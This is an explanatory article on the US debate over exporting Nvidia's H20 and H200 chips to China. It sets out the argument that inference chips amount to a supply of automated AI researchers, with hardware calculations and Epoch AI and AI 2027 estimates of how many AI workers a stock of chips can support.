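# Inference Chips for Automated AI Researchers and the H20 and H200 Export Debates

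## The argument that inference chips are a supply of researchers

The United States restricts sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Since 2025, part of the dispute over these restrictions has been about whether selling the chips would in effect supply China with AI researchers. The argument is that AI systems can now do some of the work of AI researchers and need chips to run, so a country with more of the right chips can put more of these systems to work. The dispute centres on two chips from the American company Nvidia, the H20 and the H200.

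### Training, inference and agents

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the parameters until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, as happens when a person types a question into ChatGPT and gets an answer. Training is often the step in building a model that takes the most computing power, or "compute", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress and the public by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). But a developer trains a given model once, while the total compute used for inference grows with every use.

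Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In USCC's example, a model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text, so longer answers take more chip time.

This matters more than it used to because developers have found that models do better on hard problems when they write out long working before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique inference-time scaling and credits it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Lennart Heim, an information scientist at the research institute RAND, gave a simplified example around the start of 2025 in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time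 Compute*, an interview for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. In his example, a model that once answered in one second now takes ten, and no other user can have the chips during that time. Heim also expected the line between training and inference to blur, since developers already use existing models to write data and give feedback for training new ones.

An AI agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that can make plans, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. In practice, the model runs in a loop. It writes an instruction, other software carries it out, the result is added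 to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each of these runs is inference, so an agent that works all day is doing inference for much of the day.

An automated AI researcher is an agent that does some or all of the work of a human AI researcher, such as proposing a change to a training method, writing the code to test it and reading the results. A developer can run many copies of the agent in parallel on the same stock of chips. Each copy is one running session of the model. Heim pointed out in the same interview that training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Anyone with the file can start more copies without new training, up to the number their chips can run.

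### AI chips and export licences

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designs them and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. A GPU's usefulness depends on how fast it can do arithmetic and how fast it can fetch the numbers it needs. To speed up fetching, manufacturers package the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed very close to the processor. The same GPU can usually do both training and inference. In this debate, "inference chip" generally means a chip that is good at inference relative to its other abilities, and seldom one that can do only inference.

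An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for AI chips. It can change what reaches China by moving the technical thresholds above which a chip needs a licence, or by changing how it treats applications, for example by considering each on its merits instead of routinely refusing them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). That figure counts approvals, and some of the chips may never arrive. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba,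 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government halted its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). The H200 is a more powerful chip from the same generation, Hopper, and developers use it to train and run advanced models. US export controls, introduced in 2022 and later tightened, kept the H200 from Chinese buyers until President Donald Trump said in 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. It still allows such sales, but Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

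### Somala's five premises

Venkat Somala made the fullest early statement of the argument in *Ban the H20*, a guest post that ChinaTalk published on 7 March 2025. Somala had worked at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, at the Special Competitive Studies Project, and in product and data science roles in industry. Somala urged Washington to stop sales of the H20, which was still legal to export, and the halt came the following month.

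Somala divides the contest between the two countries into innovation, meaning the development of more advanced AI, and diffusion, meaning its spread through the economy. The claim about researchers belongs to innovation. Somala names three trends that tie innovation to inference: models that reason at length, agents, and automated AI research. The third is the one that turns chips into researchers. The post does not number its steps, but they come to five premises and a conclusion:

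Premise 1: Running automated AI researchers is inference, and inference rewards different chip properties from training.

Premise 2: The stock of chips suited to inference therefore limits how many automated AI researchers can run at once.

Premise 3: More automated AI researchers make AI progress faster.

Premise 4: The United States built its export controls around training, and so let through chips that are good at inference.

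Premise 5: Chips sold to China add to its capacity for inference.

The conclusion is that the United States should restrict sales of such chips to China, because the sales give China more automated AI researchers and speed up its AI progress.

The first premise is about hardware. Somala holds that inference, especially on long texts, depends more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic speed, and that this is why the H20 beats the H100, a stronger chip that US rules kept from China, at some inference work. Agents and automated researchers tend to produce long texts because every action and result is added to the text the model must take into account. A ranking of chips by their value for training is therefore a poor guide to their value for running researchers. Older chips also stay useful longer for inference. Somala estimates that a GPU one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent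 of the current generation's inference performance.

The second premise is then close to arithmetic, since every copy takes up some chip time and a larger stock of chips can run more copies. Heim had made the same point a couple of months earlier, writing that a developer with ten times the compute of a competitor has, in essence, ten times as many AI agents, or "employees". But Heim meant compute in general, so a country that falls behind in total compute would fall behind in agents too. Somala means inference capacity in particular, which implies that a country could be well behind in the compute that suits training and still run a great many researchers on chips that nobody would choose for training a leading model. Somala adds that a developer can use spare capacity to make each copy reason for longer, or to have copies debate one another and check results, instead of running more copies.

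The third premise concerns the pace of discovery rather than the number of researchers, and Somala makes two separate claims about it. The first is that more copies can explore more ideas, and explore each more thoroughly, which directly raises the rate of innovation. The second is that the gains compound, because early breakthroughs produce better automated researchers, which are better at picking promising directions and so make further breakthroughs. On the second claim, even a small initial advantage in inference capacity could grow into a decisive lead. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, and would then expect extra chips to bring a steady benefit but not a runaway one. Bengio and colleagues treat a dramatic acceleration, for instance from AI systems speeding up AI research, as one plausible path to 2030, alongside a slowdown and a continuation of current rates.

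Somala also attaches a condition to this premise, which is that automated research needs training compute to carry out the experiments the agents propose, as well as inference compute to run the agents. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model with it. The chip time used for these tests is experiment compute, and it competes with the agents for the same budget wherever the same chips can serve both.

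The fourth premise is an interpretation of policy history. According to Somala, American officials believed that progress came mainly from training ever larger models, so they limited chips' arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them, which matter when thousands of chips train one model together. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits. Washington extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled it. The H20 complied with the tighter rules, and Somala calls it a loophole.

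Somala cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. China already had older Nvidia chips and a growing number of domestic ones from Huawei and others. Much of this hardware sits in small, scattered clusters left over from 2023, when Chinese companies rushed into model-building. Such clusters are poorly suited to training a leading model, but Somala considers them adequate for inference, which can run on a few chips at a time. More efficient software would also increase the amount of inference these chips can run. In Somala's hypothetical example, China has one fifteenth of the United States' hardware but is thirty times as efficient at inference, so it runs twice as much inference. The example assumes that American developers do not adopt the same efficiencies.

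Companies keep using chips they bought before a ban, so export controls usually take one or two years to have their full effect. If chips stay useful for inference longer than for training, the delay is longer. Somala therefore concludes that the US government should act before inference becomes the main use of compute.

The argument fits the H20 better than the H200, which Somala was not writing about. Premise 4 describes a gap in the rules, which let a chip through because they measured the wrong thing. The rules did restrict the H200, and the government then chose to license it. For the H200, the argument therefore rests on the other four premises and is an objection to that decision. The H200 is also a strong training chip, so a buyer could use it to run the experiments as well as the agents.

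### What happens to human talent

Until recently, a country that wanted more AI research needed more AI researchers. They take many years to educate, they can emigrate, and a government cannot simply buy more of them. Jordan Schneider said while interviewing Heim that China produces a huge share of the world's advanced AI research and talent. American chip controls do not directly reduce that share.

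If copies of a model can do the same work, a country's research capacity depends on its chips as well as its people. A hypothetical country with 2,000 human researchers has twice the research staff of one with 1,000. Suppose that one copy does the work of one person, and that the first country has enough chips to run 10,000 copies and the second has enough for 50,000. The totals are then 12,000 and 51,000, so the second country leads by more than four to one, and its shortage of people hardly affects the result. A government worried about a rival's talent would then have reason to look at the rival's chips first.

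How far inference chips can serve as a supply of researchers depends on how much of the job the AI copies can do. If they can write code and run tests but cannot choose which questions are worth asking, human researchers remain necessary, and each may become more valuable because one person with good judgement can direct many copies. A country with many chips and many talented researchers would then gain the most.

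The copies also have to be of a good model, but a country does not need to have trained that model itself. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and USCC describes China as the current world leader in such open models. A Chinese laboratory that wants to run automated researchers on one of them can download it for free but still has to find the chips.

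## Why running a model needs different chips from training one

Somala's first premise is that inference and training depend on different chip properties. To produce one token, a chip reads almost the whole model from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with it. Training involves far more arithmetic for each byte read. A chip can therefore be good at one and poor at the other. The H20 is an extreme case, because it reads from memory faster than the H100 but does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast.

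### How a model writes one token

Suppose a model has received a question and written half of its answer. The next token takes four steps:

1. The chip turns the latest token into a long list of numbers.
2. It passes this list through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. In each layer it reads that layer's parameters from memory and multiplies the list by them.
3. In each layer it also relates the latest token to all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. To avoid working through the whole text again every time, the chip keeps a stored record of the earlier tokens, the key-value (KV) cache. It reads this record from memory and adds an entry for the latest token.
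4. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and goes back to the first step.

A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, so the chip reads every parameter and the whole KV cache once per token. If a dense model has 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, a single H200 takes about 21 milliseconds to read those 100 GB. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 200 billion operations. The H200 can do these in about a tenth of a millisecond, so its processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

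Engineers call such work memory-bound, because memory bandwidth limits its speed and a faster processor would not help. Work limited by processor speed is compute-bound. Idle processors still draw power, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) points out, so when a model is generating text, a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

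When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, all of the tokens are known at the start, so the chip can process them together, reading each parameter once and using it for every token. With a 4,000-token prompt, the H200 in this example still needs about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters, but the arithmetic now takes about 400 milliseconds, so the work is compute-bound. Engineers call the reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training, which also handles many tokens at once. Training text is available in advance, so developers can divide it into large portions that keep the processors busy. Somala estimates that a GPU uses 30 to 50 percent of its arithmetic capacity during training and only about 10 percent during decode.

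Huawei measured both stages on its Ascend chips. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each chip processed prompts for the model DeepSeek-R1 at 6,688 tokens per second and generated text at 1,943.

### Batch size and its limits

A chip that serves one copy of a model at a time leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Serving many copies in the same step uses more of that capacity, because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to compute the next token for every copy. The number of copies served together is the batch size.

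For the parameters alone, each copy added to a batch adds arithmetic but no extra reading, so a larger batch takes little extra time until the processor becomes the limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the H200's balance point, with 16-bit numbers, at about 206 operations for each byte read, and the useful work for a single copy at about one. The H200 therefore reaches its processor's limit at a batch of roughly 200. The H20 reaches it at only about 37, because it can do much less arithmetic.

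This arrangement does not extend to the KV cache, because each copy works on its own text and needs its own cache. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that attention stays memory-bound during writing however large the batch. They calculate that for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 140 GB of parameters at two bytes each, the cache takes 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. Four copies working on texts of the longer length would need more memory for their caches than for the model's parameters.

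Caches also take up memory, so memory capacity limits the batch size before memory speed does. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs only in memory, yet Nvidia reports that it delivers up to twice the inference output. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that with some models the H100 has so little memory left after loading the parameters that it can hold only a small batch.

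In a larger batch, each copy waits longer for its next token. When Huawei's engineers required a new token at least every 50 milliseconds, they got the 1,943 tokens per second mentioned above. When they tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, they had to shrink the batch, and output fell to 538 tokens per second. An operator running research agents overnight might accept slower copies to get more total work done, but a chatbot company has customers waiting for replies.

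### The chips compared

| Chip | Processing speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Operations possible per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 74 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.4 | 582 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 412 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 625 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | about 470 |

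The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. IFP gives the processing speeds for the Nvidia chips and the bandwidths of the H200 and B300. Somala gives the memory figures for the H20 and H100. For the 910C, Tom's Hardware lists 128 GB of memory, 3.2 TB per second of bandwidth and 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The 910C's 8-bit figure follows from the efficiency Huawei reports for its own tests, and it agrees with IFP's statement that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C.

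The last column shows processing speed divided by bandwidth, which is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. A high ratio suits training and prompt reading, while a low one leaves less of the hardware idle during writing. Nvidia reduced the H20's processing speed to comply with US export thresholds but gave it more memory and bandwidth than the H100, so its ratio is much lower than the others.

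By contrast, Nvidia's ordinary chips have improved faster in processing speed than in memory. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that processing speed with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. This supports Somala's view that older chips keep their value for inference longer than for training. A chip two generations old may be far behind in arithmetic but only moderately behind in memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model writes.

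### Two loads on the same servers

An idealised calculation shows how much the type of work matters. It uses the same dense model of 100 billion parameters at one byte each, now on eight-chip servers. It covers only writing, and assumes that the chips always run at their listed speeds and lose no time communicating, that all spare memory goes to KV caches, and that the arithmetic of attention is small enough to ignore. Real servers would do worse in each of these respects.

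The output of a server is then the smaller of two limits:

Memory limit = (B × M) / (W + B × C)

Processing limit = P / (2 × N)

Here B is the batch size, M the server's memory bandwidth, W the size of the parameters in memory, C the cache per copy, P the processing speed and N the number of parameters.

Suppose first that each copy has 5 GB of cache. For Llama 3 70B, that is about 15,000 tokens, or 11,000 words, which an agent can easily accumulate in a session. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, enough for 100 GB of parameters and the caches of 133 copies. Each step generates one token for each copy and requires reading 765 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds at 32 TB per second. The server therefore generates about 5,600 tokens per second, although its processors could handle about 11,800. The H200 server holds 205 copies and generates about 7,000 tokens per second.

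If each copy has only 0.5 GB of cache, as with short questions and answers, the H20 server has room for over 1,300 copies. Its memory could deliver about 56,000 tokens per second, but its processors limit it to 11,800.

| Eight-chip server | Tokens per second, 5 GB of cache per copy | Tokens per second, 0.5 GB of cache per copy |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5,600 | 11,800 (processing limit) |
| H100 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
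| H200 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 4,600 | 46,000 |

The H20 delivers 80 percent of the H200's output on the long texts and about a sixth of it on the short ones. An H20 server with full memory becomes memory-bound when the cache exceeds about 2.4 GB per copy, and its weak processors then hardly limit its output.

The sixfold gap on short texts depends on the model being dense. Many leading models use a mixture of experts, which splits the parameters into many groups and runs each token through only a few. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory demands, because every expert has to stay loaded and the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all of them. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters per token, the H20's processing limit would rise to about 118,000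 tokens per second. The server would then be memory-bound even on short texts and would generate about 56,000 tokens per second, compared with the H200's 70,000. Ma and Patterson note that such models also need more communication between chips, which the calculation leaves out.

Calculations from listed speeds can overstate a chip's performance. They put the Ascend 910C level with the H100 on both loads, but *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C delivers about 60 percent of the H100's performance. McGuire and IFP both describe Huawei's chips as less reliable than American ones, and IFP also blames their software.

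### Whether the H20 beats the H100

Advocates of a ban on the H20 often said that it was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The claim goes back to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis that put the H20's lead at more than 20 percent. When it came out in November 2023, Nvidia had samples of the chip but had not begun mass production. In the spring of 2025, IFP repeated the figure in a report calling for a halt to H20 exports. The report cited SemiAnalysis but did not name a particular workload. Somala says more specifically that the H20 produces 20 percent more tokens per second at its peak and has a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens when the batch is small.

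The idealised calculation supports the claim for work that needs a large cache. With 5 GB of cache per copy, the H20 server produces 21 percent more output than the H100 server because it has more bandwidth and holds more copies. The H20 is also faster with very small batches, but its extra bandwidth would shorten the wait by only about 15 percent, so Somala's 25 percent must depend partly on something else. With 0.5 GB of cache and a dense model, the H100 is almost four times as fast as the H20. For reading prompts, it is nearly seven times as fast.

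The H20 is the better inference chip only for some workloads. It is somewhat better at generating text when large caches or small batches keep the processors waiting for data. This is a real but modest advantage for agents, and the H20 is much worse at some other common kinds of inference.

### Compressed caches and agents that read

Model design can also change which chip is better. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses a technique called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache. Patel and Singh estimate that this shrinks the cache roughly tenfold compared with the original form of attention. The saving would be smaller for the many other models that already share cache entries between parts of the attention mechanism.

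With a compressed cache, the chip reads fewer bytes during attention but does more arithmetic with each one. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's method does 512 operations per byte of cache, while the method in Qwen3 does 32. The H20 can do only 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so with DeepSeek's method it would spend about seven times as long on the arithmetic of attention as on reading the cache.

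If compression cuts the 5 GB cache in the worked example to 0.5 GB and each byte now requires 512 operations, the H200 server goes from 7,000 tokens per second to about 35,000. The H20 server drops from 5,600 to about 5,200. The H20 is again almost seven times slower, even though the text is the same length as before.

This is a problem for Somala's argument that very long texts stay memory-bound even though compression makes short and medium ones compute-bound. The argument may hold for chips with strong processors, but it looks wrong for DeepSeek's method on the H20, because a longer text increases attention's memory reads and arithmetic in the same proportion. *GQLA* (2026) similarly finds that attention tuned for the H800 becomes compute-bound on a later version of the H20 with even more bandwidth, leaving the chip's memory idle.

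But developers who have H20s can design models to suit them. *GQLA* proposes a form of attention that adapts to the chip, and the designers of Step-3 chose an intensity of 128, which suits several chips available in China reasonably well. DeepSeek has moved to sparse attention, which uses only part of the cache and, according to IFP, reduces both memory reads and arithmetic. A chip's value for inference therefore depends on model design as well as the chip's specifications, and an estimate based on one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

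Agents also read a great deal, which is another difficulty for the H20. A research agent reads files, papers and the output of its tests, and processing all of this is compute-bound prefill. Operators reuse the KV cache from earlier steps, so only new material needs processing at each action, but there can be a lot of it. Huawei executive Xu (2025) said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the spread of agents was lengthening the texts models work with and raising the computing power needed before the first token of an answer.

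In the worked example with 5 GB of cache, suppose that a server alternates between reading and writing, and that agents read one new token for every token they write. The H20 server then writes about 3,800 tokens per second and the H200 server about 6,400. If the agents read ten tokens for each one they write, the figures fall to about 980 and 3,700. The H200 server is then nearly four times as fast as the H20 server, compared with about a quarter faster when the servers only write. Servers that read and write at the same time can do better when there is little to read, because reading uses processors that writing leaves idle.

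An operator can also run prefill and decode on different chips, and Huawei has designed a pair for this. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill and has a memory bandwidth of only 1.6 TB per second, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The 950DT is for decode and has the same processor with 4 TB per second. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this partly because HBM is scarce in China, so it saves the fast memory for the stage that needs it. A Chinese data centre might similarly use Ascend chips for prefill and H20s for decode, although it would have to move the caches between two systems with different software.

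Huawei also recommends the 950DT for training, which shows that the difference between training and inference is not simply that one needs processing speed and the other needs memory. McGuire makes the same point. Training needs both, while inference can often manage with less processing speed. The H200 has both. The H20 lacks the processing speed, so it is poor for training and good for only some inference.

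### The H200 against Blackwell

American developers have been buying Blackwell chips, so the value of the H200 to a Chinese buyer depends partly on how far behind Blackwell it is. Nvidia advertises that the GB200, a Blackwell product that links 72 chips closely together, delivers 30 times the H200's inference performance. IFP found a much smaller gap, ranging from almost none to fivefold depending on the workload. Nvidia's figure compares performance per chip in conditions that favour the newer one, while IFP's compares performance per dollar over a range of conditions.

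IFP gets from one to the other by removing three advantages. The first is the number format, which accounts for a factor of two because Nvidia ran the Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers and the H200s with 8-bit ones. The H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits, but it can store parameters in 4 bits and convert them before use, which gives it most of the benefit when memory is the limit.

The second is networking. Nvidia's test spread a large mixture-of-experts model over many chips and sent each user tokens very quickly, which requires constant, fast communication between the chips. H200s normally have fast links only within groups of eight, and IFP calculates from Nvidia's data that they lose a factor of 3.5 when the work spreads over 64. By Nvidia's own figures, the Blackwell advantage falls from thirtyfold to fivefold when each user receives only four tokens per second.

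The last adjustment is for price, for which IFP allows a factor of 2.5. Dividing 30 by 2, 3.5 and 2.5 leaves the GB200 ahead by about 1.7 times. If the factor of six for slow service replaces 3.5, the two are equal.

The 1.7 figure depends on buyers being able to link H200s into larger groups. Nvidia advertised this for Hopper chips in 2023 but appears no longer to sell it, and IFP only suggests that Chinese engineers might manage it themselves. Industry experts told IFP to expect a penalty of 2.5 to 5 times for a large mixture-of-experts model running at normal commercial speeds on H200s in their usual groups of eight. The price factor of 2.5 also looks high. In IFP's own list of rental prices, an eight-chip B300 server costs about 1.8 times as much as an H200 server. Using 1.8 instead would turn parity into a Blackwell lead of 1.4 times, and 1.7 into 2.4, though the price of a GB200 system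 may differ.

Automated researchers could fall anywhere in this range. If they run on the largest models and must work quickly, the H200 is probably several times worse value than Blackwell. If they can work slowly in large numbers, it may be nearly as good value.

IFP's comparison also assumes that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by purchasing more of them. When a government licenses a fixed number of chips, performance per chip matters more, and the B300 has about 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth and 2.5 times its 8-bit processing speed. The comparison is also becoming outdated, since Epoch AI lists Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, at 22 TB per second, more than four times the H200's bandwidth.

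## How many automated researchers a stock of chips can run

A chip's output in tokens says little about research until someone decides how many tokens a day's research takes. The conversion itself is a single division:

Workers = tokens generated per day / tokens per human-equivalent workday

A human-equivalent workday is the AI output that matches one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. If a data centre generates 10 billion tokens a day and matching one person's workday takes 2 million tokens, the data centre supports the equivalent of 5,000 workers. One copy of the AI can do the work of several people, because it can run day and night and may write much faster than a person thinks, so the number of workers can exceed the number of copies.

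### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this formula to estimate how many workers OpenAI could run. It judged from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 percent of it, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, for inference.

Epoch AI then estimated daily token output in two ways, the first based on the computing capacity of OpenAI's chips. Those chips could do about 10^25 operations a day, given that chips use only 5 to 30 percent of their arithmetic capacity during inference. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

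The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long, and outside developers building on OpenAI's models added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed a little over 30 trillion tokens a day that summer, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

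The number of tokens in a person's workday is much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI again tried two methods. The first assumes that one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so OpenAI would be able to run about 80 million workers. The second method uses software tasks from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

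Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per workday. For comparison, Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. But the 7 million estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and much of a researcher's job was not among them.

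The chip stock has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute in December 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, divided about evenly between inference and research and development. With everything else unchanged, the inference half would support about 13 million workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026. If all of them ran only models like GPT-5, they would support about 300 million workers.

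### Dividing by the brain's computing power

Some other estimates divide a stock of computing power by the computing power of a human brain instead of using tokens. A common assumption is that the brain does 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would then support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.

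The brain method gives a lower answer because it allows far more arithmetic for each worker. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would each use about 1.4 × 10^18 operations a day, roughly a sixtieth of the brain's total. The brain method assumes that a machine needs to do as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same job. It also counts all 24 hours of the day and the arithmetic the brain does to see and move the body. Counting only the eight working hours would triple the number of workers to about 350,000.

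GPT-5 can finish many software tasks with much less arithmetic than that, so the brain method looks like a poor guide to how many agents a company can run today. It might be a better guide for a system that could do everything a person can, but the answer would still depend on how much arithmetic the brain does, which nobody knows with any confidence.

### Memory bandwidth and the AI 2027 forecast

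Epoch AI based its calculation on arithmetic speed, although memory usually limits a chip that is writing long texts. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used memory bandwidth instead. It was a supplement to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, so the paper's figures for 2027 are forecasts from early 2025.

Dean imagines a large specialised inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth, about 200 times the H100's bandwidth. It runs a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at half a byte each. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for KV caches. With texts averaging 20,000 tokens, each copy's cache takes up about 25 GB, so there is room for 440 copies.

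To write one token for every copy, the chip must read the parameters and all the caches, 16 TB in total. It can do this 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

The operator could also run fewer, faster copies. If the model is spread over ten chips and serves only ten copies at a time, each step reads only 5.3 TB, using the bandwidth of all ten chips. The same thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, because each read of the parameters serves only ten copies.

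Dean expected the leading company to have 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and to use 6 percent of them to run automated researchers. That share is equivalent to about 4,000 of the imagined chips. Dean chose a point between the extremes and arrived at 300,000 copies, each generating 230 tokens per second, about 20 times as fast as a person thinks.

At this speed, each copy would write about 20 million tokens a day. By Epoch AI's middle figure of 2.7 million tokens per workday, each copy would equal about seven workers, and 300,000 copies would equal about 2.2 million. This calculation mixes one model's speed with another model's token use, so it only shows how different the two units are. A count of 300,000 copies can't be compared directly with a count of 7 million workers.

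Dean's estimate of total computing power has held up so far. The forecast had the leading company averaging 1 million H100-equivalents over 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million during that year. The forecast's chip is more doubtful. Matching the bandwidth of 4,000 of these chips would take about 600,000 H200s. The 5 TB model would fill at least 36 H200s before any caches, far more than the usual group of eight with fast links, so a buyer of H200s could not run such a model nearly as efficiently.

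### Workers per chip

The formula is more useful for the export debate when applied to single chips. In the idealised calculation with 5 GB of cache per copy, an eight-chip H200 server generated 7,000 tokens per second and an H20 server 5,600. We assume that real servers achieve 30 percent of the ideal rate and run all day.

| Chip | Tokens per day | Workers at 8 million tokens per workday | Workers at 2.7 million | Workers at 0.8 million |
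|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 18 million | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| H100 | 15 million | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| H200 | 23 million | 3 | 8 | 28 |

An H200 therefore supports roughly 3 to 28 workers and an H20 roughly 2 to 22. A hypothetical order of 100,000 H200s would support between 300,000 and 2.8 million workers.

Epoch AI estimates that each H100-equivalent produces about 40 million tokens a day, compared with 15 million in the table. This implies about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, more than twice the table's 6 for the same number of tokens per workday. Text length probably explains part of the difference. ChatGPT's users mostly have conversations, whereas agents work with much longer texts, which Epoch AI notes would lower its estimate of how much of the chips' capacity is in use. A company that moved its chips from chatbots to research agents should therefore expect fewer than 15 workers per H100-equivalent.

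The H100-equivalent is also a misleading unit for the H20. It normally measures processing speed, by which an H20 equals only 0.15 of an H100. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, an H20 would support about two workers. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead, by which an H20 equals about 1.1 H100s and would support about 16. Multiplying China's total H100-equivalents by a fixed number of workers could therefore undercount the agents that its H20s can run on long texts by a factor of seven.

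The table counts only the tokens that agents write, which makes the H20 look better than it should. If agents also read ten tokens of new material for every token they write, the range falls to about 1.5 to 15 workers for an H200 and 0.4 to 4 for an H20.

### The assumption that moves the answer most

The uncertainty about the length of a workday in tokens is much greater than the difference between the chips:

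| Assumption | Range | Change in the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per human-equivalent workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| Share of arithmetic capacity in use | 5 to 30 percent | 6-fold |
| Parameters used per token | 50 to 300 billion | 6-fold |
| Compressed or uncompressed cache, on an H200 | 35,000 or 7,000 tokens per second per server | 5-fold |
| OpenAI's total stock of chips in 2025 | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75-fold |
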